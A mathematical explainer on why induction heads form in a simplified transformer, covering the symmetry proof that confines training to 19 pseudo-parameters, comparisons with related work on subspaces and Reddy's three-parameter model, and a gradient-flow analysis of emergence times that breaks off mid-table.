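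Omitting the value matrices is probably the largest simplification. In an ordinary transformer, a head has to learn what to copy as well as where to look. Here, every head copies complete rows from the start, so training only has to find the right positions and read out the right slot. The 2026 follow-up by Musat and colleagues restores several heads, a residual stream to which layers add their outputs, and sinusoidal position embeddings. It keeps the merged key-query matrices, and its main theorem still assumes fixed value maps that write to mutually orthogonal subspaces. The paper only sketches how the result would extend to learned value maps.

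## Why training stays in a nineteen-dimensional subspace

With D = 16, a gradient step on a batch of sequences can change most of the simplified model's 7,168 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways if it starts from exactly zero weights and uses the population loss and isotropic data. These 19 ways correspond to the pseudo-parameters of the block matrices. The weights with this block structure form an invariant subspace, so training that starts there never leaves it. Isotropic here means that multiplying all items and labels by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged, and so does multiplying all position vectors by an orthogonal matrix.

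An orthogonal matrix E satisfies EᵀE = I. It rotates or reflects vectors, preserving their lengths and dot products. Independent standard normal vectors are isotropic, but independence isn't necessary, since vectors drawn at random so that they are always orthogonal to each other are isotropic too. The result holds after every step, for any learning rate, any number of pairs N and any even D.

Consider, for example, the first-layer weight that compares the third coordinate of the attending position's content with the seventh coordinate of the attended position's content. Suppose the gradient from one sequence pushes this weight up. Flipping the sign of the third coordinate in every item and label gives an equally probable sequence, whose gradient pushes the weight down by the same amount. The two gradients cancel in the average, so the weight stays at zero. This argument requires the rest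 of the network to respond in the same way to both sequences, and most of the proof shows that it does.

### Rotating the data

The proof is by induction over training steps. We assume that the weights have the block structure at some step, then replace every item a by Ea, every label b by Eb and every position vector p by Fp, where E and F are orthogonal matrices.

E can be any orthogonal matrix, but F must commute with M, the matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. An item carries p and its label carries Mp. After the replacement, the item carries Fp and the label carries MFp, which must equal FMp. Muşat and colleagues therefore use block-orthogonal matrices for F, which apply the same half-size orthogonal matrix R to both halves of a vector and may also swap the halves.

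Consider two positions with contents x and x′ and position vectors p and p′. Their first-layer score is

α₁ xᵀx′ + α₂ pᵀp′ + α₃ pᵀMp′

and after the replacement it becomes

α₁ xᵀEᵀEx′ + α₂ pᵀFᵀFp′ + α₃ pᵀFᵀMFp′

EᵀE and FᵀF are the identity, and FᵀMF = FᵀFM = M, so the score and therefore the softmax weights stay the same. Each record is an average with these weights, so its content half is multiplied by E and its position half by F, just like those of the original vectors.

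The second layer compares content only with content and position only with position, so the same calculation applies to all twelve β parameters. The output layer adds up content vectors, each multiplied by a number, which means that the prediction ŷ becomes Eŷ. The target b_q becomes Eb_q, and the loss is the same as before:

‖Eb_q − Eŷ‖² = ‖b_q − ŷ‖²

### From the loss to the gradient

The gradient of each block also changes in a simple way. In the output layer, the block that reads a part v of the final row has the gradient

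2v(ŷ − b_q)ᵀ

If v is a content vector, the replacement turns this matrix, G, into EGEᵀ. If v is a position vector, the result is FGEᵀ.

In an attention layer, take the block that compares a part u of the attending position with a part u′ of the attended position. Its gradient is a sum over pairs of positions k and l:

G = Σ (∂L/∂sₖₗ) uₖ u′ₗᵀ

The derivative ∂L/∂sₖₗ is a number that measures how the loss responds to the score between the two positions. The replacement does not change it. In the second layer, it depends on dot products between the prediction error and the content vectors that the head could fetch, and E rotates all of these vectors together, which leaves their dot products unchanged. The first layer affects the loss only through the records, and the chain rule again gives dot products between vectors of the same kind. Only the outer vectors uₖ and u′ₗ change, so G becomes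 EGEᵀ, FGFᵀ, EGFᵀ or FGEᵀ, depending on which parts the block compares.

Now let G be the average gradient over the whole distribution. Because the data are isotropic, the replacement leaves this average unchanged. G must therefore satisfy one of the following conditions for every permitted E and F:

| Parts that the block relates | Condition | Form of G |
|---|---|---|
| content and content | G = EGEᵀ | cI |
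| position and position | G = FGFᵀ | cI + dM |
| content and position | G = EGFᵀ or G = FGEᵀ | 0 |

Here c and d are numbers that can differ between blocks and change during training.

The first row follows from sign flips and swaps. Let E flip the sign of coordinate j. EGEᵀ is then G with the off-diagonal entries of row j and column j negated. Since EGEᵀ equals G, these entries must be zero. Now let E swap coordinates i and j. This exchanges the diagonal entries Gᵢᵢ and Gⱼⱼ, so they must be equal. G is therefore a multiple of the identity.

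For two position parts, we can divide G into four quarters of size D/2 by D/2. An F that applies R to both halves turns each quarter Q into RQRᵀ, so each quarter is a multiple of the identity by the argument just given. An F that swaps the halves exchanges the two diagonal quarters and exchanges the two off-diagonal quarters. The quarters in each pair must therefore be equal, so G = cI + dM.

The second number also has a geometric explanation. Every permitted F maps vectors with equal halves, (h, h), to vectors of the same form, and vectors with opposite halves, (h, −h), to vectors of that form. The gradient can therefore scale the two kinds differently, by c + d and c − d.

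In the mixed case, setting E = I and F = −I gives G = −G, so G is zero. Negating all position vectors leaves the data equally probable but flips the sign of any comparison between content and position.

By induction, weights that start at zero keep the block structure throughout training. Zero weights have this structure, with all 19 parameters equal to zero. If the weights have it at one step, the average gradient has it too, so subtracting a multiple of the gradient preserves it.

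The argument needs only symmetry under sign flips, swaps of coordinates and the swap of the two halves, so it also covers vectors whose entries are independently +1 or −1, even though their distribution is not isotropic. It also depends little on the task. If the target were the sum of all the labels, it would still rotate with the content vectors, and training would stay in the same 19-dimensional subspace. This is another reason the block structure alone cannot explain the induction head.

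### Counting the directions

The number 19 comes from counting pairs of parts. Each pair of content parts contributes one parameter, each pair of position parts contributes two, and mixed pairs contribute none.

In the first layer, each position has one content part and one position part. The content pair gives one parameter and the position pair gives two, so this layer has 1 + 2 = 3. By the second layer, each position also has a record, so it has two parts of each kind. This makes four content pairs and four position pairs, which give 4 + 8 = 12 parameters. The final row has four content parts and four position parts, but only the content parts contribute, one parameter each, because the output is a content vector. The total is 3 + 12 + 4 = 19.

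The number of parameters grows with depth. A third layer with one head would add 48 parameters and double the output parameters from four to eight, for a total of 71.

### The general principle

The same reasoning applies far beyond transformers. Suppose that a group of orthogonal transformations g acts on the weights W and never changes the loss, so that L(gW) = L(W). Differentiating gives

∇L(gW) = g∇L(W)

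If every g leaves W unchanged, this becomes ∇L(W) = g∇L(W), so every g leaves the gradient unchanged too. A gradient step from W then leads to another point that every g leaves unchanged. The set of all such points is a linear subspace.

*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) develops this principle for neural networks in general. It compares two ways of teaching a network a symmetry. The first builds the symmetry into the layers by making them equivariant, so that transforming a layer's input transforms its output in the corresponding way. The second, data augmentation, trains an unrestricted network on randomly transformed examples. The paper proves that if the unrestricted network's weights are equivariant at the start, training on the augmented data keeps them equivariant.

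The conditions for this result are fairly mild. The nonlinear functions must respect the symmetry, the loss must be invariant under it, and the architecture and its parametrisation must be compatible with it. The result holds for gradient flow and for gradient descent on the full augmented loss. Augmentation changes nothing if the data are already symmetric, as they are in the task of Muşat and colleagues. The 19 pseudo-parameters can therefore be understood as the coordinates of the equivariant weights, with E acting on contents and F on positions.

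Invariance does not imply that the subspace attracts nearby weights. Consider the loss

L(x, y) = (1 − (x − y)²)²

Swapping x and y does not change the loss, so training that starts with x = y keeps them equal. In fact, neither changes at all, because the gradient is zero everywhere on that line. But if x and y differ by 0.001 at the start, gradient flow increases the difference until it reaches 1, where the loss is zero. The line is therefore invariant but unstable. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that, in their setting too, a solution can be stable as long as the layers have to be equivariant, but unstable once the network can leave the subspace.

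### An exact subspace and an approximate one

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer made an earlier, similar-sounding claim about image classifiers in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). For a task with k classes, they took the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. They then measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors during training. In three networks trained on ten-class image sets, this share began low and soon rose close to 1.

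The subspace also became fairly stable. After about 100 steps, the subspace spanned by the top ten directions overlapped substantially with the one at much later steps, whereas the subspace of the next ten directions kept changing. For a wider range of models, Gur-Ari and colleagues used an indicator that takes less computation, the cosine between the gradient and its product with the Hessian. Its average lay between 0.86 and 0.99 in the cases they tabulated, including one trained with the Adam optimiser and two with random labels. They estimate that a random vector inside the top subspace would give about 0.87. They conclude that gradient descent may happen mostly in this subspace.

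The subspace that Muşat and colleagues found can be derived from the symmetry before training begins, and it contains the whole path of the weights. The top subspace that Gur-Ari and colleagues describe has to be computed from the Hessian at each point, it drifts, and it contains most of the gradient, but not all of it. They illustrate their finding with a two-class model in which each class shrinks to a single point. The gradient stays in the top subspace there because the data occupy only two directions. In the induction task, the data fill all D directions equally, so the parts of the gradient outside the subspace cancel.

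A large share of the gradient also need not produce a large share of the progress. For example, gradient descent on the loss 50x² + y²/2, starting at x = 1 and y = 10 with a learning rate of 0.02, changes x to −x and multiplies y by 0.98 at each step. At least 99% of the gradient's squared length is always in the x direction, yet x only alternates between 1 and −1. After 100 steps, the loss has fallen from 100 to about 51 entirely because of the change in y, and training x alone would not have reduced it.

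A better test is to restrict training to a subspace and see whether the network still learns. Song, Ahn and Yun did this in 2024, and *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) applies the same test to subspaces of the training Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the trained weights respond to small changes in the initial ones. Stochastic gradient descent made no progress in the large "bulk" subspace, but in either of two smaller subspaces, with about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, the final test loss was not much worse than in ordinary training. This suggests that an ordinary network may not need all its directions. However, these subspaces were found by measuring a particular training process rather than by proof, and they have far more than 19 dimensions.

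### Random starts

In practice, networks start from random weights. Muşat and colleagues justify starting from zero as an approximation to small random weights, a common argument in theoretical work. But a random start lies almost entirely outside the subspace. If all 7,168 weights are independent with the same variance, the subspace contains on average 19/7,168, or about 0.3%, of the weight vector's squared length. The approximation depends on the part outside the subspace being small in absolute terms and staying small.

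Nordenfors and colleagues derive equations that show what this requires. Write the weights as X + Y, with X in the subspace and Y perpendicular to it. For symmetric data and small Y, their result becomes

dX/dt = −∇L(X) + O(‖Y‖²)

dY/dt = −H(X)Y + O(‖Y‖²)

where H is the Hessian of the population loss. A small departure Y has only a second-order effect on the movement inside the subspace, so at first X changes almost as if Y were zero. Whether Y shrinks or grows depends on the curvature of the loss in the outside directions. The theorem of Muşat and colleagues says nothing about this curvature.

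In their model, training from a random start cannot in general reach the subspace completely. Four blocks of W₂ and one block of W₃ can affect the loss only through the query's own position vector, which is zero, so they have no gradient on any sequence. Without weight decay, these 1,280 of the 7,168 weights keep their random initial values, which do no harm on this task. The other 23 blocks could reach the subspace, but this is unproved. The 2026 follow-up has the same gap. Musat and colleagues prove that their larger subspace is invariant, but show only by experiment that training approaches it.

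If separate key and query matrices both start at zero, training never changes them. The general principle suggests starting both as small multiples of the identity instead, so that exact gradients preserve their block structure. This requires a head as wide as the stream, because a non-zero multiple of the D-by-D identity has rank D. Ordinary random initialisation does not start the matrices this way.

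### Data without the symmetry

Of the assumptions, isotropy probably fits language worst. It makes all directions of the content space interchangeable, but words differ in frequency and have stable relations to one another. Even giving all items and labels the same non-zero mean m would break the symmetry, because the average gradient could then contain the matrix mmᵀ, which is not a multiple of the identity.

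Fixed associations between items and labels also break the assumption of rotational symmetry. Suppose the label b of an item a is always Ca, for a fixed matrix C. Rotating both vectors by E turns the relation b = Ca into b = ECEᵀa, which is the same relation only if C commutes with E. The gradient can then contain C, and the model can store the association in its output matrix. The assumption therefore rules out in-weights learning and the directions it would use. Musat and colleagues restore these directions by replacing rotations with relabellings of tokens that preserve the associations.

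### Other optimisers

The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but some common additions, such as momentum and weight decay, also keep training in the subspace. Momentum adds up past gradients, and weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Neither operation moves a point out of a linear subspace.

It is less obvious that Adam stays in the subspace, because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, which is not a linear operation on the matrix. The following argument is an inference and not part of the published proof. The matrices I and M are never non-zero in the same position, so each entry of a structured gradient is either zero or belongs to exactly one pseudo-parameter. Entries of the same pseudo-parameter are equal (up to sign in other conventions) and have the same history, so Adam rescales them equally. It also leaves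 the zeros at zero, so with exact gradients it stays in the subspace.

This depends on the M in the model. If M were a rotation with entries of many different sizes, Adam would tend to even out those sizes and destroy the pattern. Sampling noise is also likely to be worse with Adam. An entry whose average gradient is zero receives only noise, and Adam divides that noise by its typical size, so even weak noise can produce sizeable steps.

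### Sampling noise and the check with stochastic gradient descent

Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. A finite batch is almost never symmetric, so its gradient points partly out of the subspace. Averaging over 512 sequences makes the standard deviation of this noise about 23 times smaller than it is for a single sequence.

Nordenfors and colleagues measured this kind of drift in small image classifiers. They trained networks whose layers respected rotations by 90 degrees, then removed the restriction and continued training on augmented data. In the architecture that satisfied all their conditions, the weights were about 10⁻⁷ away from the equivariant subspace after 50 steps of full-batch gradient descent, and about 5 × 10⁻³ away after 50 steps with batches of 100 images. With batches of 25 or 100, the distance later settled near 10⁻³ instead of returning to zero,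 and with single images the weights moved much further away. So the exact result can remain a good description when batches are reasonably large, at least in these networks.

Muşat and colleagues checked their own theorem by training the simplified model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate of 1 and batches of 512 sequences. They set D to 16 and plotted the weight matrices at three points in each run:

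| Pairs in the context (N) | Training steps at which they plotted the weights |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100, 200, 400 |
| 8 | 200, 400, 800 |
| 16 | 250, 500, 1,000 |

The plots show the predicted block structure despite the noise. The run with N = 16 is useful because its 32 item and label vectors cannot all be orthogonal in 16 dimensions, and the theorem doesn't require them to be.

This check relaxes only the assumption of exact gradients, since the data were still isotropic. It also relies on visual inspection of plots, whereas a numerical check would measure the share of the weights' squared length that lies in the subspace and compare it with the random baseline, calculated above as 0.3% at D = 16. The plots do show that sampling noise at this batch size does not hide the structure during the first few hundred steps, when the model learns the task.

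## The three parameters that form the head

The block matrices leave 19 pseudo-parameters free, and these allow at least two circuits that solve the task. Muşat and colleagues trained all the weights of the simplified model and tracked the pseudo-parameters as the loss fell. The three that form an induction head, α₃, β₂ and γ₃, grew large.

### The nineteen values during training

The main run used D = 32 and N = 16, which gives the model 28,672 weights, with a learning rate of 1 and batches of 256 sequences. Muşat and colleagues measured each pseudo-parameter as the component of the weights along its direction. The direction of α₃, for example, is zero everywhere except in the block that compares position vectors, which contains the matrix M. M contains 32 ones, so α₃ is proportional to the average of the 32 weights in those places. Averaging removes much of the sampling noise. The measurement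 still works if the weights have drifted out of the subspace, but it doesn't detect the drift.

The parameters α₃, β₂ and γ₃ grew as the loss dropped, and at the end of training they were the only ones the model had clearly learned. Of the other 16, β₃ to β₆ cannot change on this task, and the remaining 12 ended up small.

At least one of these 12, γ₂, should still move early on. Before the attention layers have learned anything, all attention weights are equal, so the query's record holds the average of all the contents in the sequence. The second head retrieves the same average. γ₂ adds the average from the record to the prediction and γ₃ adds the one from the second head, so exact gradients raise both parameters at the same rate. They diverge only when attention stops being uniform. γ₂ should then shrink again, because the average it adds is mostly error.

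The equal weights at the start may also explain why training builds this circuit and not the one that copies positions, which needs α₁ and β₁₀. An untrained first layer averages over everything up to the current position, and later positions have more to average. An item therefore makes up a larger share of its own label's record than of any later label's, and earlier labels' records contain no trace of it. This gives β₂ a weak but useful signal from the beginning, while β₁₀ gets almost none. β₁₀ compares the position vectors in the query's record with those elsewhere, and the untrained record contains every pair's position vectors in equal amounts, so raising β₁₀ raises all pairs' scores equally. β₁₀ can pick out the right label only after α₁ has grown, and the position that α₁ would fetch is useful only after β₁₀ has grown. This explanation is an inference from the model's equations, since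 the experiments show only which parameters grew.

### Training only three of them

The fact that α₃, β₂ and γ₃ grow while the loss falls doesn't prove that they cause the fall, and they might need help from other parameters that later fade. Muşat and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the weights confined to these three directions. The curves were very similar to those of ordinary training, and the head formed slightly earlier. Since nothing else could change in these runs, the three parameters must have produced the drop in the loss.

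They plotted the same comparison for two other sizes:

| D | N | Weights in the full model | Item and label vectors per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 28,672 | 32 |
| 16 | 32 | 7,168 | 64 |
| 32 | 8 | 28,672 | 16 |

The middle row is the hardest case because 64 random vectors in 16 dimensions overlap a good deal, so the query partly matches many wrong items.

The small head start in the restricted runs probably comes from γ₃. In ordinary training, γ₂ and γ₄ also add averages of the context to the prediction. This removes some of the error that would otherwise increase γ₃, and β₂ grows more slowly when γ₃ is smaller. The effect should be modest, because the output parameters hardly affect each other's growth while they are all small.

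Training provably needs only 19 dimensions, but the finding that three of them account for the induction head comes from observing particular training runs. The claim that these three can form the head without the other 16 rests on the ablation, which covered three settings of a single task. I expect the claim to hold more widely, given the argument about β₁₀, but this hasn't been proved.

The ablation also shows that the three parameters are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. The reverse experiment, holding α₃ and β₂ at zero and training the rest, would test whether gradient descent can find the position-copying circuit when the usual one is unavailable. Both experiments require a model whose useful directions are known in advance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses a related method in less simplified transformers, clamping chosen activations during training.

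### Reddy's network and the competition with memorisation

Gautam Reddy's *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* had earlier described an induction head with three parameters. Reddy worked in the opposite direction, simplifying a trained network until only a few parameters were left.

The task can be solved with or without an induction head. Each sequence contains eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a target item whose label the network must predict. Each item belongs to a class and consists of that class's fixed vector plus a little noise. Each class has one of 32 labels, which stays the same throughout training. In the standard sequences, at least one of the eight items belongs to the target's class, so the network can either copy the label from the context or memorise the label of every class.

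The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer feed-forward classifier, which is deep enough to memorise all the classes. Reddy measured in-context learning on classes that never occurred in training, so memorised labels could not help. He measured in-weights learning on classes from training, but drew the context at random so that the target's class almost never appeared in it.

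More classes, more variation within each class, and more items of the target's class in the context (burstiness) all favoured in-context learning at the expense of in-weights learning. Earlier work had found the same pattern in a 12-layer transformer. Reddy suggests that the network learns both solutions independently, at different speeds, until the loss is close to zero. More classes slow down memorisation, and more examples in the context make the induction head form faster. Whichever solution the network learns first removes the error that would have driven it to learn the other.

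This explains why the network learned both to memorise and to use the context when the frequency of a class was inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are. It memorised the common classes and used the context for the rare ones. The same reasoning explains why the network always ended up memorising if some training sequences were not guaranteed to contain an item of the target's class, since copying could then no longer bring the loss to zero.

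### What changes before the jump

To study the timing, Reddy mixed in sequences with new classes, which only an induction head can solve. In-context accuracy rose slowly, then jumped to nearly 100%. Before the jump, the first layer's attention was uniform and the second layer's showed no clear pattern, so it was unclear what the network was learning during the slow stage.

His hypothesis was that it learned to answer with some label from the context. Eight of the 32 labels appear there, so picking one at random raises the accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. Four progress measures, each an average over 1,000 test sequences, supported this:

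| Progress measure | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability of answering with a label from the context | slow stage |
| Second-layer attention from the target to all the labels together | slow stage |
| First-layer attention from each token to the one before it | jump |
| Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | jump |

The early rise of the first two measures doesn't show that the jump depends on them. To test whether it does, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model whose attention scores are set directly by three numbers. The first is the score from each token to the token before it, with all other scores in that layer set to zero. The layer stores what it fetches in a separate buffer, which corresponds to the record in the simplified transformer. The second number multiplies the match between the target and each position's buffer. The third is added to the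 target's score for every position that holds a label, whether or not the label is correct. He trained these numbers together with the classifier.

The reduced model made the same abrupt jump even with the label bonus fixed at zero, so the target does not first have to learn to attend to labels in general. The two remaining parameters describe only the attention of an induction head. Together with the classifier, they were enough to reproduce every effect of the data distribution seen in the full network.

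However, learning to answer with labels from the context does seem to matter. Reddy removed this intermediate step by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every context, so guessing a label from the context was no better than guessing any label at random. Only two of six training runs found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly converged to a worse one.

### Three nested logits

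To explain the jump, Reddy reduced the classifier to a single number as well. This gives a loss that depends on three parameters, which he calls β₁, α and ξ. Their roles match those of the pseudo-parameters, although the Greek letters are confusingly different:

| Role | Pseudo-parameter | Reddy's symbol |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: a label attends to the item before it | α₃ (α) | β₁ |
| Second layer: the query matches the records | β₂ (β) | α |
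| Output: the fetched label raises its own logit | γ₃ (γ) | ξ |

With the letters α, β and γ, and with C for the total number of labels, the model is

y = β · exp(α) / (exp(α) + N)

z = γ · (exp(y) − 1) / (exp(y) + 2N)

z′ = γ · exp(y) / (exp(y) + 2N)

L = ln(1 + (N − 1) exp(−z) + (C − N) exp(−z′))

The second-layer score of the correct label, y, equals β times the share of its first-layer attention that the label gives to its item. The number of competing tokens varies with the label's position, so the model uses N as a typical value. The second softmax turns y into attention weights, and γ turns these weights into logits. The gap z is between the correct label's logit and that of any other label in the context, and z′ is the gap to a label outside the context. Each parameter acts inside a softmax, and the next parameter multiplies that softmax's output. This is what Reddy means by nested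 logits.

The nesting makes the parameters depend strongly on each other. For N = 8 and C = 32, the formula gives these losses:

| α | β | γ | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.005 |

The attention layers make no difference without γ, and α makes no difference unless β is also in place. Once γ and β are both in place, raising α from 0 to 5 removes almost the entire loss. When Reddy ran gradient descent on this loss with all three parameters starting at zero, γ rose gradually until the loss fell off a "cliff", where the two attention parameters, α and β, grew rapidly.

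At zero, the loss has a slope only in the direction of γ, and the slope is

∂L/∂γ = −(C − N) / (C(2N + 1))

This is about −0.044 for the numbers above. It is zero when C equals N, which makes the starting point a saddle, from which small fluctuations lead either to the induction head or towards the worse solution. This reproduces the mixed results of the experiment with eight labels. The task of Muşat and colleagues doesn't have this problem at the start, because its output is a vector and predicting a small multiple of the average content is always better than predicting zero. The loss therefore has a nonzero slope in γ for any number of pairs.

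### From assumed parameters to derived ones

Muşat and colleagues write that Reddy's three parameters correspond exactly to theirs. The parameters play the same roles, but their values and equations differ. Reddy's ξ measures how well a classifier separates a fixed set of labels, whereas γ₃ scales a vector that the model has never seen before. Reddy also treats the items that the second head fetches along with the labels as noise and leaves them out of his formula.

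The more important difference is that Reddy chose the parameters because they describe an induction head, while Muşat and colleagues let gradient descent change every weight. Reddy's model can therefore explain when the head forms, but not why the weights should take that form. In Muşat and colleagues' work, symmetry reduces the possibilities to 19 directions, and in their experiments the weights move along only the three that Reddy had assumed. They derive most of the reduction, but the last step, from 19 to three, is still empirical.

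A reduced model can misrepresent the order of events in training, because rescaling one parameter changes how fast gradient descent moves it relative to the others. In the simplified transformer, the directions of α₃, β₂ and γ₃ each consist of D ones. Gradient descent on the weights therefore moves all three pseudo-parameters at 1/D times the rate of gradient descent on the three numbers themselves, so the reduced model preserves their relative speeds.

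Neither the theorem nor the ablation covers the competition with memorisation that Reddy studied. In the 2026 follow-up, Musat and colleagues studied a model that can memorise associations. Learning concentrated on four directions: the same three as before and one that predicts a token's usual partner directly from the token. When they projected the weights back onto these four directions after every training step, the dynamics again closely matched those of the unrestricted network. The memorising direction grew first and weakened the gradient for the other three, which delayed the induction head.

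## How the three parameters grow and how long it takes

Training only α, β and γ reproduces the drop in the loss, so Muşat and colleagues analyse training time with these three parameters alone. Three differential equations describe how the parameters grow. When the number of pairs in the context, N, is large, γ grows first, then β and finally α, and the total time increases with the square of N.

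### The added assumptions

The analysis of training time adds five conditions to those of the subspace proof:

- Only α, β and γ can change, and all three start at zero.
- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, at a learning rate of 1.
- All items, labels and position vectors have length one. Items and labels are orthogonal to each other, and so are the position vectors and their swapped versions.
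- The query always repeats the last item, a_N, so the correct answer is always b_N.
- No position attends to itself.

The third condition requires D to be at least 2N. Muşat and colleagues justify it by noting that one could either preprocess the inputs with a whitening transformation, which removes correlations between them, or consider a very large D, where suitably scaled random vectors are almost orthogonal.

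### The loss in closed form

With these assumptions, we can calculate the model's output by hand. In the first layer, the last label, b_N, can attend to the 2N − 1 positions before it. Its own item has a score of α and the others have a score of 0, so the share of its attention that goes to the item is

ρ = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

No other record available to the query contains a_N, because every other position comes before that item or is the item itself. In the second layer, the query therefore gives b_N a score of βρ and everything else a score of 0. Write s for the exponential of this score:

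s = exp(βρ) = exp(β e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2))

The softmax gives b_N a weight of s/(s + 2N − 1) and each of the other 2N − 1 positions a weight of 1/(s + 2N − 1). The output layer multiplies the resulting average by γ. Since all the vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the squared distance to the target is

L = 1 − 2γ s/(s + 2N − 1) + γ² (s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²

The second term lowers the loss as more of the model's output points towards b_N. The third term is the squared length of the whole output, including the vectors that should not be in it. The loss is the same for every sequence that meets the conditions, whichever vectors it contains.

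### Three equations for the growth

Under gradient flow, each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to it. This gives

dγ/dt = 2s/(s + 2N − 1) − 2γ (s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²

dβ/dt = 2(2N − 1) ρ s γ/(s + 2N − 1)² · [1 − γ(s − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)]

dα/dt = β(1 − ρ) · dβ/dt

At the start, only γ moves, at a rate of 1/N. The rate of β contains the factor γ because better attention cannot lower the loss until the output layer uses the second head's output. The rate of α contains both γ and β because the information the first layer writes has no effect until the second layer uses it. The factor in square brackets stays close to 1 until the second head's attention concentrates on b_N.

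The last equation also yields an exact relation between α and β, which the paper does not state. Dividing dα/dt by dβ/dt removes time, and integrating from zero gives

α + (e^α − 1)/(2N − 2) = β²/2

for N of at least 2. (With a single pair, the label has only one position to attend to, so α has no effect and never changes.) α is therefore always smaller than β²/2. When β reaches 1/2, α is still below 1/8, and α can reach 1/2 only after β has passed 1.

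### What drives each parameter

The context average that the untrained second head returns contains the correct label with a weight of 1/(2N). The loss at this stage is

L = 1 − γ/N + γ²/(2N)

and it is lowest at γ = 1. The model thus first learns to output the context average. With 100 pairs, this lowers the loss from 1 to only 0.995. The benefit shrinks as N grows, and so γ takes longer to learn in longer contexts.

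β can then use the record that the untrained first layer leaves at the last label, in which the queried item has a share of 1/(2N − 1). The effect is weak for two reasons. The record contains only a small amount of the item, and the second head gives the label only a small amount of attention that a higher score could increase. Each of these contributes a factor of about 1/(2N), which is why β grows at a rate of order 1/N².

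While ρ is small, α grows about β times as fast as β, so it grows more slowly than β until β reaches 1 and faster afterwards. A larger α puts more of the item into the record, which strengthens the signal for β, and a larger β in turn strengthens the signal for α.

The large-N calculation below shows that, once β and γ are in place, α reaches 1/2, the threshold Muşat and colleagues use, only after a further wait about 78% as long as the time β needed. They write that a very strong gradient quickly drives the emergence of α at this stage, which isn't quite right by their own threshold, because the fast growth comes later.

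### The order and the times

Muşat and colleagues define the emergence time of a parameter as the first time at which it reaches 1/2. Their theorem gives the order

T_γ < T_β < T_α

and the times

T_γ = Θ(N), T_β = Θ(N²), T_α = Θ(N²)

Θ(N²) means that, for large N, the time lies between two fixed multiples of N². The proof divides training into three stages and bounds the growth rates in each.

In the first stage, all three parameters are below 1/2. The score βρ is then of order 1/N, so s is 1 plus a term of order 1/N. The equation for γ then gives a growth rate between 1/(2N) and 1/N, apart from corrections of order 1/N², so γ takes between about N/2 and N units of time to reach 1/2. The rates of α and β are at most of order 1/N², so in this time they can grow only to order 1/N. For large N, this is far below 1/2, so γ reaches 1/2 first.

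The second stage lasts until β reaches 1/2. During this stage, γ stays between 1/2 and 3/2, because its rate is positive at 1/2 and would be about −1/(2N) at 3/2. With γ in this range and s close to 1, β grows at a rate between two fixed multiples of 1/N², so it takes a time of order N² to reach 1/2. Throughout the stage, α grows more slowly than β because the factor β(1 − ρ) is less than 1, so β is the second parameter to reach 1/2.

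In the third stage, β and γ are both at least 1/2, so α grows at a rate of at least 1/(8N²), up to smaller terms. Since α has to grow by at most 1/2, this stage takes a time of at most about 4N². The argument also requires s to stay close to 1, which could fail if β grew too large during this stage. But β grows at a rate of at most 3√e/(4N²), so it gains at most about 4.95 in a time of 4N² and stays below about 5.45, well under the limit of 20 used in the proof. Since α emerges after β, its emergence time is also at least of order N², which completes the proof.

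The paper has two minor errors. The summary at the start of the appendix swaps the total times of α and γ, and the proof sketch in the main text gives α a rate of smaller order than 1/N², which contradicts the lower bound in the full proof. The full proof has the correct order and rates.

### The times for large N

The theorem gives the order of magnitude, but the equations also determine the constants. The following calculation is not in the paper. It assumes that N is large and that e^α is still much smaller than 2N. In that case, s is close to 1, s + 2N − 1 is close to 2N, and the equation for γ becomes

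dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N, so γ ≈ 1 − e^(−t/N)

The other two equations become

dβ/dt ≈ γ e^α/(2N²) and α ≈ β²/2

γ approaches 1 within a few multiples of N, which is a negligible time compared to N². If we set it to 1, only β remains:

dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2)/(2N²)

Solving for the time at which β reaches a given value gives

t ≈ 2N² ∫₀^β e^(−u²/2) du

The integral is the area under a bell curve between 0 and β. As β goes to infinity, this area approaches √(π/2), so the approximate solution goes to infinity by time √(2π)N².

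| Event | Time for large N | Time for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches 1/2 | 0.69 N | 69 |
| β reaches 1/2 | 0.96 N² | 9,600 |
| α reaches 1/2 (β ≈ 1) | 1.71 N² | 17,100 |
| Growth runs away | 2.51 N² | 25,100 |

One time unit corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1 if the steps act directly on the three parameters. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the first of the four times and quadruples the other three.

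### Why the loss falls so suddenly

The true parameters don't become infinite, because the softmax in each layer saturates. Once e^α is comparable to 2N, the approximation fails, and the full equations have to take over. Solving them numerically for N = 100 gives the following values, rounded:

| α | β | γ | First layer: label's attention to its item | Second layer: query's attention to the label | Loss | Time left until α = 7 |
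|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.995 | 7,600 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9% | 0.6% | 0.99 | 220 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.98 | 50 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 43% | 2% | 0.94 | 13 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 67% | 7% | 0.74 | 4 |
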